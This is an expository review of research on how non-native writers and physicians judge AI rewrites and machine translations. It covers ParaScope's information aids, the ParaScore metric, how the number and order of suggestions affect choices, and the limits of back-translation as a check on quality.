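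In Du and Chen's study, learners accepted 71% of ChatGPT's suggestions about local matters, such as grammar and phrasing, and 87% of those about larger matters, such as content and organisation. Du and Chen report that learners took up local feedback more frequently, which is true of the raw numbers (127 against 119) because ChatGPT made more local suggestions. Perhaps learners were readier to reject changes in wording because they had some way of checking them, whereas they couldn't use a dictionary to decide whether to reorganise an argument. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap falls from 16 percentage points to 8 without one learner, who rejected 14 changes of wording and none of the larger ones, and the larger suggestions may simply have been better.

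One of several explanations Tao and colleagues give for uncritical acceptance, taken from Ranalli's 2021 work, is that students defer to automated writing tools because they see them as more knowledgeable than themselves. But people can defer to a tool without trusting it much. One participant interviewed by Kim, Kim and colleagues doubted the quality of what he produced with AI tools, but used them because it was "still better than writing without them".

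Accepting every rewrite can be sensible. If 80% of the rewrites are good, and a writer would judge 70% of them correctly on her own, she will make fewer wrong decisions by accepting them all. This is less sensible when accepting a bad rewrite does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as when a request to a professor comes out rude.

Writers also may not think checking is worth the effort. Seven of the 15 interviewees had given up on getting a satisfactory result. One said that fixing every error without help would take too much effort, and had mostly stopped trying to get the nuances right.

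For *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 first-year students at a Chinese university who had revised an essay with chatbots such as Doubao, Kimi and DeepSeek. Some accepted the revisions without question, and one explained, "It always writes better than I do." Others kept their own sentences when the new ones no longer expressed what they wanted to say. Zhang and colleagues chose the students to represent different ways of using AI, so the interviews do not show how common each is. The assignment also made changes unusually easy to notice, because students had to copy out the revised essay and mark the differences in coloured pen.

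One student gave the chatbot instructions such as "Use simple words" and "Make it more like my level." The result may be less polished, but the student has fewer unfamiliar phrases to look up and is more likely to notice when a word changes the meaning.

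## ParaScope: five aids for choosing among AI paraphrases

The writers in the early interviews switched between a rewriting tool, a translator, a dictionary and a search engine. ParaScope, which the Korean student used to choose "assistance and opinion", puts checks like these in one window and records which ones people use. Kim, Le and colleagues (2025) report the full results in *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools*, a later version of their 2024 paper, and call the five signals "information aids".

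To use ParaScope, a writer selects some text and presses a keyboard shortcut. A box opens below the cursor with four rewrites on the left and a panel on the right, which stays empty until the writer clicks the button for one of the aids. GPT-3 produced the rewrites from a prompt that included two short examples and asked for four variations of the selected text. The prompt contained nothing about the email or its recipient, so the writer had to judge whether a rewrite suited a professor.

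| Aid | How ParaScope produced it | Share of requests in which writers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | ParaScore, an automatic measure of paraphrase quality, as a bar and a percentage | 47.7% |
| Back-translation | Papago, a Korean company's translator, put each rewrite into Korean | 63.2% |
| Explanation | GPT-3.5 compared the tone and suitable uses of the rewrite and the original in under 40 words | 40.7% |
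| Example sentences | Up to ten random matches from newspapers, magazines and journals in a large collection of American texts | 7.0% |
| Frequency | Counts of phrases of up to four words in the same collection, in total and by year | 8.9% |

The 22 participants were Korean university students who already knew at least one rewriting tool. Five rated themselves A2, ten B1 and seven B2 on the European scale of language ability, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient). After a tutorial in which they tried each aid separately, they had about 20 minutes to write an email, such as a request to correct a grade. They could use any of the aids, or none.

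Writers rarely used the last two aids, which required typing a search. Eight participants said that deciding what to look up and typing it took too much effort. But the buttons always appeared in the same order, with these two last, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced what people clicked.

### Why aided requests ended in acceptance more often

The students asked for rewrites 258 times, between 4 and 27 times each. They accepted one of the four rewrites in 61.6% of cases and otherwise closed the box. They accepted a rewrite in 130 of the 193 cases where they had opened at least one aid (67.4%), compared with 29 of the 65 where they had opened none (44.6%).

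Writers decided when to open the aids, though the aids may still have persuaded some of them. Some participants said they used the aids because they couldn't tell which rewrite was best. Others already had a favourite and wanted to confirm it, so they had largely decided before opening an aid. A writer who dislikes all four rewrites at a glance has no reason to open one. If 22 of the 36 rejections without aids were of this kind, excluding them would raise the unaided acceptance rate to 29 of 43 requests, or 67.4%, the same as the rate with aids.

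Proficiency could also explain the gap. On average, A2 students opened an aid in 92% of their requests, B1 students in 81% and B2 students in 48%. If weaker writers also accept more rewrites because their sentences need more help, acceptance will be higher among aided requests even if the aids don't affect anyone's decisions.

Back-translation was the most popular aid, but writers who used it were not significantly more likely to accept a rewrite. Writers were more likely to accept one when they used the score or the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that a translation into Korean helps people understand a rewrite but not judge its fluency or tone. This is plausible, since two English wordings can translate the same way, as "ratio" and "proportion" did.

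Back-translation may still be useful despite the missing association with acceptance, because a good check leads people to reject some texts as well as accept others.

The explanations may have been reassuring in this way. The prompt included six sample explanations for GPT-3.5 to imitate, and all six end with a situation where the rewrite could be used. None includes a warning about awkward phrasing or lost meaning. A student writing to a professor could still infer that a rewrite suited to "friends or peers" was too casual. But the prompt contained no instruction to point out changes in meaning, such as "feedback" becoming "opinion".

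### Quick screening and tie-breaking

Fifteen participants used the aids to get a rough idea of the rewrites and narrow them down. In the first seconds of a decision, they mostly opened the score, the back-translation or the explanation. When people took longer, example sentences and frequency made up a larger share of use, partly because only the hard decisions were left by then.

Five participants used example sentences when an explanation left them uncertain. One said an explanation doesn't cover every context, so examples helped confirm the right use of an expression. Four used frequency to decide between rewrites that seemed equally good, and six used the score.

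Breaking a tie this way is harmless if the two rewrites are equally good. But they may only seem equal because the writer can't see the difference, for instance when one is slightly rude. A writer who then relies on a word count or a score will choose the polite version only by luck, unless that measure is related to politeness.

Students with less English used more aids per request, about 2.4 at A2, 2.0 at B1 and 1.2 at B2. The difference was especially large for the score, which A2 students opened in 72% of their requests on average, B1 students in 51% and B2 students in 19%. One A2 student relied on the score because "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do." ParaScore does not measure how good the English is, though the student may well be right about the model that wrote the sentences.

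### What the score measures

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced ParaScore in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* as a way for researchers to evaluate paraphrases automatically. The full version also compares the output with a paraphrase written by a person. Nobody had written one for the students' emails, so ParaScope would have needed the version without it:

Score = Sim(X, C) + ω × DS(X, C)

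X is the original and C the rewrite. Sim is their similarity in meaning, which Shen and colleagues calculate with BERTScore, a measure that compares the numerical representations a language model gives to the words. DS adds or subtracts points for changed wording, and ω sets how much this counts. DS depends on d, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence:

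- If d is at most 0.35, DS = d × (1.35/0.35) − 1.
- If d is above 0.35, DS = 0.35.

An exact copy gets −1. The value rises as the wording changes, up to a cap of 0.35. Shen and colleagues set this cap because, in their data, people gave higher ratings to paraphrases with more changes only up to about that point.

They illustrate this with paraphrases of "NLP is a potential research field", where NLP stands for natural language processing. The DS values below follow from their formula.

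| Rewrite | d | DS | Human rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP is a promising research field | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.4 |
| NLP is a promising study area | 0.53 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| The NLP field has high potential | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The first rewrite probably got a low rating because it changes so little. That makes sense when testing a paraphrase system, but not when helping a non-native writer. If she typed "a potential research field", she probably made a mistake, since the phrase means something that might become a research field. Replacing one word fixes it, and "research field" is more common than "study area". The first rewrite may therefore be the best of the three for her, yet it is the only one that loses points for its wording. Seven ParaScope users said they wanted to make only small changes to their own sentences.

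The formula also gives the maximum score for changed wording to the rewrite that the Korean student chose. Her original, "I need your help and feedback.", has 30 characters, and "I would appreciate your assistance and opinion." has 47. The change therefore takes at least 17 edits, so d is at least 17/47, or about 0.36. The formula gives no credit for the improvement in politeness. The change from "feedback" to "opinion" can lower the score only through Sim, and the two words are fairly close in meaning.

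Kim and colleagues asked participants what they considered when choosing a rewrite. Participants mentioned whether it sounded natural, had an appropriate tone and used words that people really use. The formula has no term for any of these. Some also checked that a rewrite kept their meaning, which the score does address.

Even as a measure of paraphrase quality, ParaScore is only moderately accurate. The version that needs no human paraphrase for comparison correlated with people's ratings at 0.49 for English tweets and 0.40 for Chinese sentences. At 0.49, the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. BERTScore alone did equally well on both sets, so ParaScore's points for changed wording added almost nothing. Those points did help when Shen and colleagues added exact copies of the original sentences and rated them zero, but rewriting tools seldom offer exact copies.

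Ten participants wanted to know how ParaScope calculated the score or what it meant. Because the score appeared as a percentage, they could also have mistaken it for the probability that a rewrite was right.

Some participants tried to make sense of the score from the other aids. One doubted it until the back-translation and explanation made it possible to "accept the reasoning behind the score". This participant had found a reason to like the rewrite and mistaken it for the reason behind the score. The explanation could not contain that reasoning, because GPT-3.5 had been given the original and the rewrite but not the score, and was told to compare tone and use.

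### Whether the writers chose well

Thirteen participants said having several aids made them more confident in their decisions. It is unclear whether this confidence was justified, because Kim and colleagues didn't label the rewrites as good or bad, or ask for a confidence rating with each choice. This also meant they couldn't measure calibration, over-reliance or under-reliance.

To test whether the accepted rewrites improved on the originals, the researchers had 24 native English speakers compare 112 student sentences with the rewrites that replaced them. Three people judged each pair. The judges found the rewrite more natural in 65% of comparisons and more polite in 67%. According to an automatic checker, the average number of spelling and grammar errors per sentence fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

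These results show that GPT-3 usually improved the students' sentences, but not that the students chose well among its suggestions. The judges never saw the three rewrites that a student didn't choose, so picking one of the four at random might have done just as well. The judges also weren't asked about meaning, so "assistance and opinion" could have been preferred on both questions. The effect of the aids is even less clear, because the students used them for 100 of the pairs and worked without them for only 12.

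Judges thought the student's own sentence sounded more natural in about a third of comparisons. Some of this may be a matter of taste, but it supports a request from 11 participants to see the aids for their original sentence as well. One of them called the original "essentially a fifth option." ParaScore can't usefully rate the original, because it works by comparing a rewrite with it, but a measure of fluency alone could rate all five options.

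To find out what an aid does, researchers can assign it at random. Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, an experiment on learning new English slang such as "delulu" and "brain rot". They recruited 234 people whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese. Each participant saw the slang in social media posts, and had either no aid or one of four:

- a short definition by an AI model
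- a rewrite of the post in simpler English
- an AI explanation of the word's meaning and use
- the word's page in the Merriam-Webster dictionary

Participants then wrote a message with each word, and native speakers rated the messages. The explanations led to the largest improvement over having no aid. This is better evidence for explanations than the ParaScope logs, because participants didn't choose which aid to use.

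But participants also judged messages written by others. For each word, they saw one message that native speakers had rated highly and one they had rated lower, and said how appropriate the word was in each. The type of aid made no significant difference to these judgments. Judging someone else's sentence is closer to what a ParaScope user does than writing a new one, so an explanation that helps people use a word may not help them choose among rewrites. Participants also generally rated their own communication more highly than native speakers did, so the added confidence that 13 ParaScope users felt may not have been justified.

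### The number of suggestions

Kim and colleagues offered four rewrites because they took an earlier experiment to show that non-native writers benefit most from three to six suggestions. For that experiment, reported in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four emails each. About 40% of the participants were native English speakers. As they typed, a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained further on company emails suggested phrases of up to four words to come next. Each participant wrote one email with no suggestions, one with a single suggestion at a time, one with three and one with six.

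| Suggestions at a time | Lists from which people accepted one | Time to choose | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 196 seconds |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 seconds | 188 seconds |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 seconds | 209 seconds |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 seconds | 247 seconds |

People accepted more suggestions when they had more to choose from, and edited fewer of those they accepted. They also spent significantly longer on the email with six suggestions than with one or none. 62% thought three suggestions was the right number, and 44% thought six was.

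Non-native writers accepted a suggestion from 17% of lists, compared with 12% for native writers, and their acceptance rose more when lists had more suggestions. Buschek and colleagues conclude that non-native writers seemed to benefit more from having several suggestions. But the researchers also ask whether these writers accept more because the suggestions are more helpful to them or because they find problems harder to spot. If problems are harder for them to spot, a longer list gives them more chances to accept a bad suggestion.

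The only direct evidence on this is weak. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes made erroneous suggestions. Native language did not significantly predict how readily they accepted these errors, but the analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so it could have missed a real difference.

The case for showing four rewrites is also weaker than it looks, because Buschek and colleagues tested four suggestions only in a small pilot, not in their main experiment. Their study was also about continuing a sentence, which is a different task from choosing a rewrite. Someone who sees six short phrases can ignore them and keep typing, whereas a ParaScope user has asked for help and must compare four complete versions of something she has already written.

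### The order of suggestions

People tend to choose suggestions at the top of a list more often than those below. When Buschek and colleagues showed three suggestions, people accepted the first 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. With six, the rate fell from 5.8% for the first to 1.6% for the last two. But the researchers had sorted the lists by the probability the model assigned to each phrase, so the top suggestion may often have been the best one.

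Random ordering removes this problem. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code suggestions, one above the other in random order, while they worked on their own projects. The programmers took the top suggestion in 86% of 11,604 choices.

If one suggestion in each pair was better, it was at the bottom about half the time. Users chose the bottom suggestion in 14% of cases. Even if all of those choices were right, they picked the better suggestion in only about 28% of the cases where it was at the bottom. This matters less if the two were often equally good. The top suggestion was also slightly easier to accept, because it took one key instead of two.

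Chi and colleagues argue that people weren't pressing the key automatically, because they took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion. But they may have spent that time reading only that suggestion. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took nine seconds, and took longer the more alike the two were, as expected if they were comparing them. Choices of the top suggestion showed no such pattern. When *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the data, it kept only choices of the bottom suggestion, since people who chose the top one may hardly have looked at the other.

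The bias is much weaker among people whose task is to compare, who have more reason to read both options than programmers in the middle of their work. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators had to justify every choice between two AI-written replies, and they preferred the second in 43.6% of cases and the first in 39.2%.

A student with an email to finish is probably somewhere in between. If she takes the first rewrite that seems acceptable, the order of the rewrites matters as much as any of the aids. A tool that sorted them by ParaScore would tend to put small corrections lower down, where she might never read them.

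### Too many things to check

A writer who opens the first three aids for all four rewrites has four percentages, four Korean sentences and up to about 160 words of explanation to read. Five of the 22 participants found the number of aids stressful. One said there was so much to refer to that it "got in the way of making a decision." Another felt compelled to use every aid, even for easy sentences, and found this inefficient but believed it improved the writing.

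More participants described benefits. Ten liked having everything in one place, and 12 were glad to leave part of the decision to the tool. Whether that is good depends on which part. A writer can sensibly use Papago to get the rough meaning of an English sentence, but she shouldn't rely on ParaScore to judge whether the sentence is polite.

To reduce overload, Kim and colleagues propose showing the score, translation and explanation first and the other aids on request. They also suggest adapting the tool to the user's English, with the score shown by default for less proficient writers. This would suit those writers' preferences, but it would give the most prominent place to a number that doesn't measure tone or idiom, and they are the least able to notice when it is misleading. Showing a back-translation by default would at least give them something they can judge.

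Designers can also make the rewrites easier to compare. *LLMartini* (2025) describes a tool that highlights how the outputs of several language models differ and lets users combine parts of them. In a user study, people worked faster and with less mental effort with the tool than with conventional methods.

Five ParaScope users wanted to combine rewrites in this way. One had written "I figured out that there was a mistake", and took "discovered" from one suggestion and "miscalculation" from another. ParaScope couldn't combine suggestions inside the box, so the participant had to type the new sentence. A combined sentence also needs its own check, because the aids apply only to the rewrites it came from.

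Highlighting differences could also help writers notice changes in meaning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several AI responses at once had no significant effect on people's perceptions of the system, but some users compared the responses to check whether they were consistent. A ParaScope user could do the same and see, for example, that three of her four rewrites keep the word "feedback" while the fourth uses "opinion". She could then look up "opinion" to check whether it changes her meaning.

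## Ptakopět: translating a text back to check it

ParaScope's users opened the back-translation into Korean more often than any other aid, and physicians use the same check on translated instructions. For example, an English speaker might write a request to a Czech hotel, have a system translate it into Czech and then back into English, and compare the result with what she wrote to judge whether the Czech is right. But the back-translation can mislead her. It can correct an error in the Czech, so she relies on a bad translation. It can also introduce a new error, so she rejects a good one.

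*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) describes how Babelfish, a free online translator of the time, turned the English idiom "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*. It seems to have taken "tit" for the bird and left "tat" untranslated. Translating back word by word, it produced "tit for tat" again, so an English speaker would have seen a perfect match.

In the false alarm, the original sentence was "Select this link to look at our home page." The Italian translation was quite acceptable, apart from a possible gender error, but it came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Anyone judging by the back-translation would have rejected a usable sentence.

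Some errors don't show up even in a faithful back-translation. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well language models command 30 languages, gives a Czech sentence with the wrong grammatical case after the verb for "avoid". The sentence means "We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future." Back-translation would give the hotel guest a correct English sentence with no sign of the mistake in the Czech, so it can help her check adequacy but not fluency.

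### Somers's objection

Journalists and website owners were already testing free translation tools by translating texts into another language and back. Specialists distrusted the method, but Somers knew of no published experiment on it, so he ran two.

In one test, Somers used five online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, and then to translate them back. He scored each translation against a human one, and each returned text against the original. His main measure was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. If the round trip were a good guide, the returned texts would have scored high when the translations did. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, which is close to zero. With another word-matching measure it was 0.61, which Somers thought far too weak to help anyone choose a system.

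In the other experiment, Somers tested whether round-trip translation could show which texts are easy to translate. He compared three hard texts with the story of Goldilocks, some weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The correlations were −0.31 and 0.59, but six texts are too few for either figure to be reliable. He concluded that round-trip translation is good for "absolutely nothing", quoting an old protest song.

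He attributed the result to those systems translating word by word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. Translating back the same way recovered most of the original words, so even the worst translations could score well after the round trip. One English sentence about a Russian court case came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". It still contained about two thirds of the original's words, which raised its BLEU score.

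A person would have noticed at once that this sentence was garbled. The experiments therefore show that counting words is a poor way to judge round-trip translations, a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion suggests. Somers acknowledges this at the end and says he would like to repeat the work with human ratings. His "tit for tat" example is a stronger objection to users checking translations this way, because a human reader would not have noticed anything wrong.

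Zhuo, Xu and colleagues later found, in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, that round-trip translation does allow accurate automatic evaluation with neural systems. But ranking systems is easier than checking one sentence, as the hotel guest must, because errors on the return trip can average out over many sentences. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites earlier work in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

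### Requests in Czech and Estonian

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested how back-translation affects people writing in a language they don't know. They had 52 English speakers, 49 of them native, use a web tool called Ptakopět.

Participants saw screenshots of real web forms, each containing a short request in English, such as a special request to a hotel. They had to convey the request in Czech or Estonian by typing English into the tool, which translated as they typed. They could reword the English as often as they liked, and once satisfied, they rated their trust in the translation from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 2,486 of these tasks.

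For every scene, the tool switched each of three signals on or off at random:

- Back-translation showed the output in English again.
- Error marking coloured words red where a quality estimation system predicted a mistake, along with the English words behind them.
- Rewrites offered other ways of putting the English. The researchers produced these by sending the sentence through 41 languages and back.

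Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then rated the translations from 1 to 5, without seeing them as a participant would. They gave separate scores for fluency, how well the translation matched what the participant had typed, how well it matched the request in the form, and overall quality.

| Signals shown | Scenes | Participants' confidence | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | about 3.1 | about 4.2 |
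| Back-translation | 311 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Error marking | 304 | 2.84 | 4.13 |
| Rewrites | 302 | 3.61 | 4.17 |
| Back-translation and error marking | 331 | 3.71 | 4.26 |
| Back-translation and rewrites | 304 | 4.07 | 4.22 |
| Error marking and rewrites | 298 | 3.41 | 4.12 |
| All three | 307 | 3.81 | 4.19 |

The averages in the top row, about 3.1 and 4.2, are estimates calculated from the averages for the whole experiment and the number of scenes. The published paper prints the same figures for scenes without signals as for scenes with rewrites alone. This must be a mistake, because the paper also marks the difference in confidence between the two as significant.

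Zouhar and colleagues report that back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points. With the corrected top row, the increase is about 0.7. Quality was less than a tenth of a point higher with back-translation, which was not a significant difference.

Rewrites raised people's confidence when they had no back-translation, even though rewrites contain no information about the Czech or Estonian translation. Quality was slightly lower with rewrites, by 0.01 to 0.07 points in the comparisons that don't depend on the estimated row. Perhaps people felt reassured after looking through other wordings and keeping their own, or thought a suggested wording must be safe.

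Error marking made people less confident in every combination, but this doubt had little basis because the quality estimation system was poor at finding wrong words. On the best of the three Czech translation systems, it scored 0.14 on a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

### Why quality hardly moved

A check can improve a translation only if the user changes something after seeing it. In almost 69% of scenes, the researchers found no earlier complete version of the text, so participants had apparently confirmed the first full sentence they wrote. They also spent little extra time when shown a back-translation. The median scene took 50 seconds with back-translation alone and 46 seconds with no signals.

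The translations also had little room for improvement, since they scored 4.19 out of 5 on average. The ratings cover only translations that participants confirmed. Participants could skip a scene if they gave a reason, so if back-translation led someone to give up on a bad translation, that benefit would not appear in the results.

### Whether the added confidence was a mistake

The finding may be a warning, as the paper's title suggests. But without signals, participants' confidence was about 3.1, while native speakers rated the quality at about 4.2. The translation researcher Jindřich Libovický argues in his blog Machine Translation Weekly (2021) that people distrusted these mostly reliable translations because everyone has seen machine translation fail spectacularly. If he is right, the participants started out too doubtful and back-translation corrected that.

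This is plausible for the average. With back-translation alone, confidence was 4.15 and quality 4.24, but the near match proves little, because a 4 for confidence isn't necessarily equivalent to a 4 for quality. The average also can't show whether confidence rose for the good translations or the bad ones. If 90 out of 100 translations are good, adding one point of confidence to all 100 raises the average by 1, while adding 1.1 points only to the good ones raises it by 0.99. The averages are practically the same, but only in the second case has the user become better at deciding what to send.

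Across all scenes, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was 0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was weak partly because most ratings were high on both scales, and because the native speakers agreed only moderately with each other, so even a perceptive participant could not have matched their ratings closely. Zouhar and colleagues do not report how the correlation differed with and without back-translation, which would show whether back-translation brought confidence closer in line with quality.

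One result suggests that participants' confidence did not depend only on translation quality. The researchers used three Czech systems, one of which was a faster imitation of the best. Native speakers rated the imitation lower than the best system (4.19 against 4.33), but participants trusted it just as much (3.73 against 3.70). Because it responded quickly, they also sent it more than twice as many requests per scene. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that, for participants, its speed made up for its lower quality. If so, part of the trust participants reported in a translation was satisfaction with the tool.

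Knowing a little of a related language may help more than any of the signals. Participants who knew Polish or Russian were more confident than average, at 3.95, and produced better translations, at 4.44.

### Rewording the source

Someone who can't edit Czech can still improve it by changing the English. Zouhar and colleagues give three examples of participants who did this:

| First wording | Meaning of the Czech | New wording | Meaning of the new Czech |
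|---|---|---|---|
| "I teach my son English" | The Czech word is for an Englishman | "English language" | Correct |
| "make a payment by mobile" | Paying for a mobile phone | "from my mobile" | Correct |
| "my ID has expired" | Correct | "my ID is out of date" | The ID has become obsolete |

In the two successes, the new English is less ambiguous. "English" can mean a language or a nationality, and the extra word makes clear which is meant. The participant with the expired ID instead replaced an exact verb with a less precise phrase. The new Czech sounds old-fashioned and contains a grammatical error.

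Back-translation could well have exposed the "Englishman" error. It would have been much less useful for the ID, because "out of date" is a good English translation of a Czech word meaning obsolete. The phrase would then have come back exactly as the participant typed it, and she would have had good reason to accept the translation.

Rewording can also make a text easier for the system to translate while moving it away from what the writer was asked to say. For scenes with an earlier complete version, the researchers compared that version with the final one. With back-translation alone, the final translation matched the participant's own English 0.33 points better, but that English matched the request in the form 0.24 points less well. The translation matched the request only 0.10 points better than before, which was not significant.

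Raters may have been too strict, since, as Zouhar and colleagues point out, they might have treated any change of wording as a change of meaning. The problem should also be smaller outside the laboratory, where the writer knows what she wants to say and can reject a rewording that loses it. But she has to compare the final back-translation with what she originally meant, not just with the latest sentence in the box.

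### Back-translation with current language models

The best Czech system in the experiment had won a translation contest in 2019, and all the systems predate the large language models that people now use. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 large language models on translating from English into 29 languages and back. They used 100 short English texts, most chosen because their meaning is easily lost in translation. Three smaller models compared each returned text with the original and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning remained. On a sample of 300, their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of professional linguists.

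Four strong recent models averaged between 4.33 and 4.51. Numbers, dates and idioms, which have traditionally caused mistranslations, mostly came back intact. The models often lost who did what. A sentence like "she dismissed his concerns" would return as "the concerns were dismissed". A user who sees that can't tell whether the Czech also leaves out who dismissed them or only the English back-translation does. The user could replace "she" with a name and try again.

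*M-GATE* reports reassuring results for round trips, but the linguists who validated its ratings compared the English texts with each other and did not assess the translation in between. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions may cancel out. They also cite a similar benchmark, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), which found strong agreement between round-trip scores and people's preferences among models. As with the earlier systems, a method that ranks models well can still miss an error in a single message.

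*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on individual English translations that language models had made from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The researchers translated 3,000 of these back into Pali and measured how much of the original wording had disappeared. Checking the 20% that lost the most wording would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. But only 23.2% of the flagged translations had a major error, and the sample contained an unusually large number of risky passages. A simpler score caught slightly more of the major errors, 71.0%.

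### When the return translation repairs too much

Oksanen measured how often the return translation hides an error. He took farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and used software to plant 5,332 errors in the translations, such as "300 hours" for "30 hours" or "should" for "must". He instructed a small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to translate the altered sentences into English without correcting anything. He then used automatic rules to check whether each planted error appeared in the English.

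He did this with the model as released, and again after training it further on other manuals from the same manufacturer. The table leaves out deleted conditions such as "after cleaning" because the rules were not reliable for judging them.

| Planted error | Visible before training | Visible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% |
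| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| Removed "not" | 85% | 66% |
| All of these | 87% | 67% |

In one Estonian manual, the altered sentence meant that used oil "should" be collected. The trained model translated it back into English as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company," so a safety expert who reads only English would have approved the altered sentence.

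Oksanen traces this partly to how manuals are written. Where the English has "must", the other language often has a plain imperative, so the model learned to write "must" whatever the translation contained. It hid over 70% of the weakened obligations in sentences close to its training texts, and 37% to 49% in new ones. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality went up, so a company choosing a back-translator by those scores would have picked the one that hid more errors.

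False alarms were common too. Before training, the rules found a difference in 26% of back-translations of harmless edits, such as a decimal comma in place of a point. A human reader would probably disregard some of these differences.

The model is tiny by current standards, so the percentages won't apply to the models most people use. A larger model might more faithfully follow the instruction not to correct anything. But it is also better at predicting what a manual or an email to a hotel normally contains, so it could make more convincing repairs.

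### Using the same model in both directions

People who ask a chatbot for a translation often ask the same chatbot to translate it back. This probably hides errors. If a model wrongly treats a Czech word as meaning "expired", it may use that word in the translation and then turn it back into "expired". A different model might translate the word back correctly, which would reveal the error.

Neither study shows how often this happens. Burkert and colleagues used the same model for both directions throughout, so they cannot compare it with using a different model for each. Oksanen planted the errors, which shows how a model handles errors it did not make but not whether it would detect its own. A direct test would collect wrong translations made by one model, have that model and several others translate them back, and count how often a reader could see the error in each back-translation.

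Using a different model to translate the text back would probably help when the first model has a word's meaning wrong. It would help less with sentences like the one about used oil, because any model trained on many manuals may default to "must". Someone worried about a particular obligation or prohibition could ask a model about it directly, for example whether the translated text requires the oil to be collected or only recommends it. She would still be relying on a model's reading of a language she doesn't know.

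If the hotel guest asks for a back-translation in the same conversation, the model can copy her original English, so a perfect match may be weak evidence that the Czech is accurate. She can avoid this by starting a new conversation and pasting in only the Czech. In *M-GATE*, each return translation was likewise a separate request, without the original sentence.

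## Physicians deciding whether to hand over a translated instruction

Back-translation made people writing to Czech hotels more confident, but most of their translations were good and a mistake would have done them little harm. Mehandru and colleagues compared back-translation with a quality estimation label on emergency department discharge instructions, where a mistranslated dose could injure someone.

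The 65 physicians knew no Chinese. Almost half saw patients with limited English every day, and about three in ten used Google Translate at least once a month to write discharge instructions. Each physician read 28 sentences from six real instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version. They said whether they would give the Chinese to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. The researchers then randomly gave 30 physicians a label and 35 a back-translation, also from Google Translate, and all 65 judged the same sentences again.

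Physicians had to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instruction with the patient, so a patient who didn't get the translation would still have heard the instruction in Chinese. The physicians also had to ignore lawsuits and regulations.

Three bilingual physicians had judged the translations separately. They found 15 adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated the clinical risk of each on a five-level scale from insignificant to life-threatening. Nine translations carried at least a moderate risk. The right decision was to give the adequate translations and withhold the inadequate ones.

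### Turning a score into three labels

The quality estimation system, COMET-QE, scores a translation from −1 to 1, and a positive score means better than average. Few physicians would know how to interpret a score of 0.09, so the researchers replaced the numbers with three verbal labels. To choose the cut-offs between labels, they had a bilingual physician judge 125 translated sentences from simulated consultations. For every possible cut-off, they then plotted the share of bad translations it would catch against the share of good ones it would wrongly flag.

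| Score | Label, shortened | Adequate | Inadequate | At least moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 to 1 | Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.072 to 0.101 | Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| −1 to 0.072 | Preserves only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The middle label covers less than 1.5% of the scale, yet 10 of the 28 translations fell into it, so a slightly different score could easily have changed their label. A translation that scored 0.05 would be better than average for the system and still get the worst label.

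The labels also suggest too much certainty. "Consistent with the source" reads like the result of a check, but 4 of the 14 translations with that label were inadequate, including two of the nine risky ones. COMET-QE predicts how people would rate a translation's general quality, which is a poor guide to danger when one wrong word can reverse the meaning of an otherwise accurate sentence.

Other automatic scores have the same weakness. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study of Spanish translations by language models. The scores often missed wrong medication instructions, omitted warnings and lost negations. If "take with food" becomes "do not take with food", most of the words still match. The parallel with COMET-QE is loose because several of the Colorado scores,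 unlike COMET-QE, compared each translation with a reference translation.

### The overall result

Labels raised physicians' mean confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6. This score rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises it in wrong ones. With back-translation, the score's rise from 7.9 to 8.6 was not significant.

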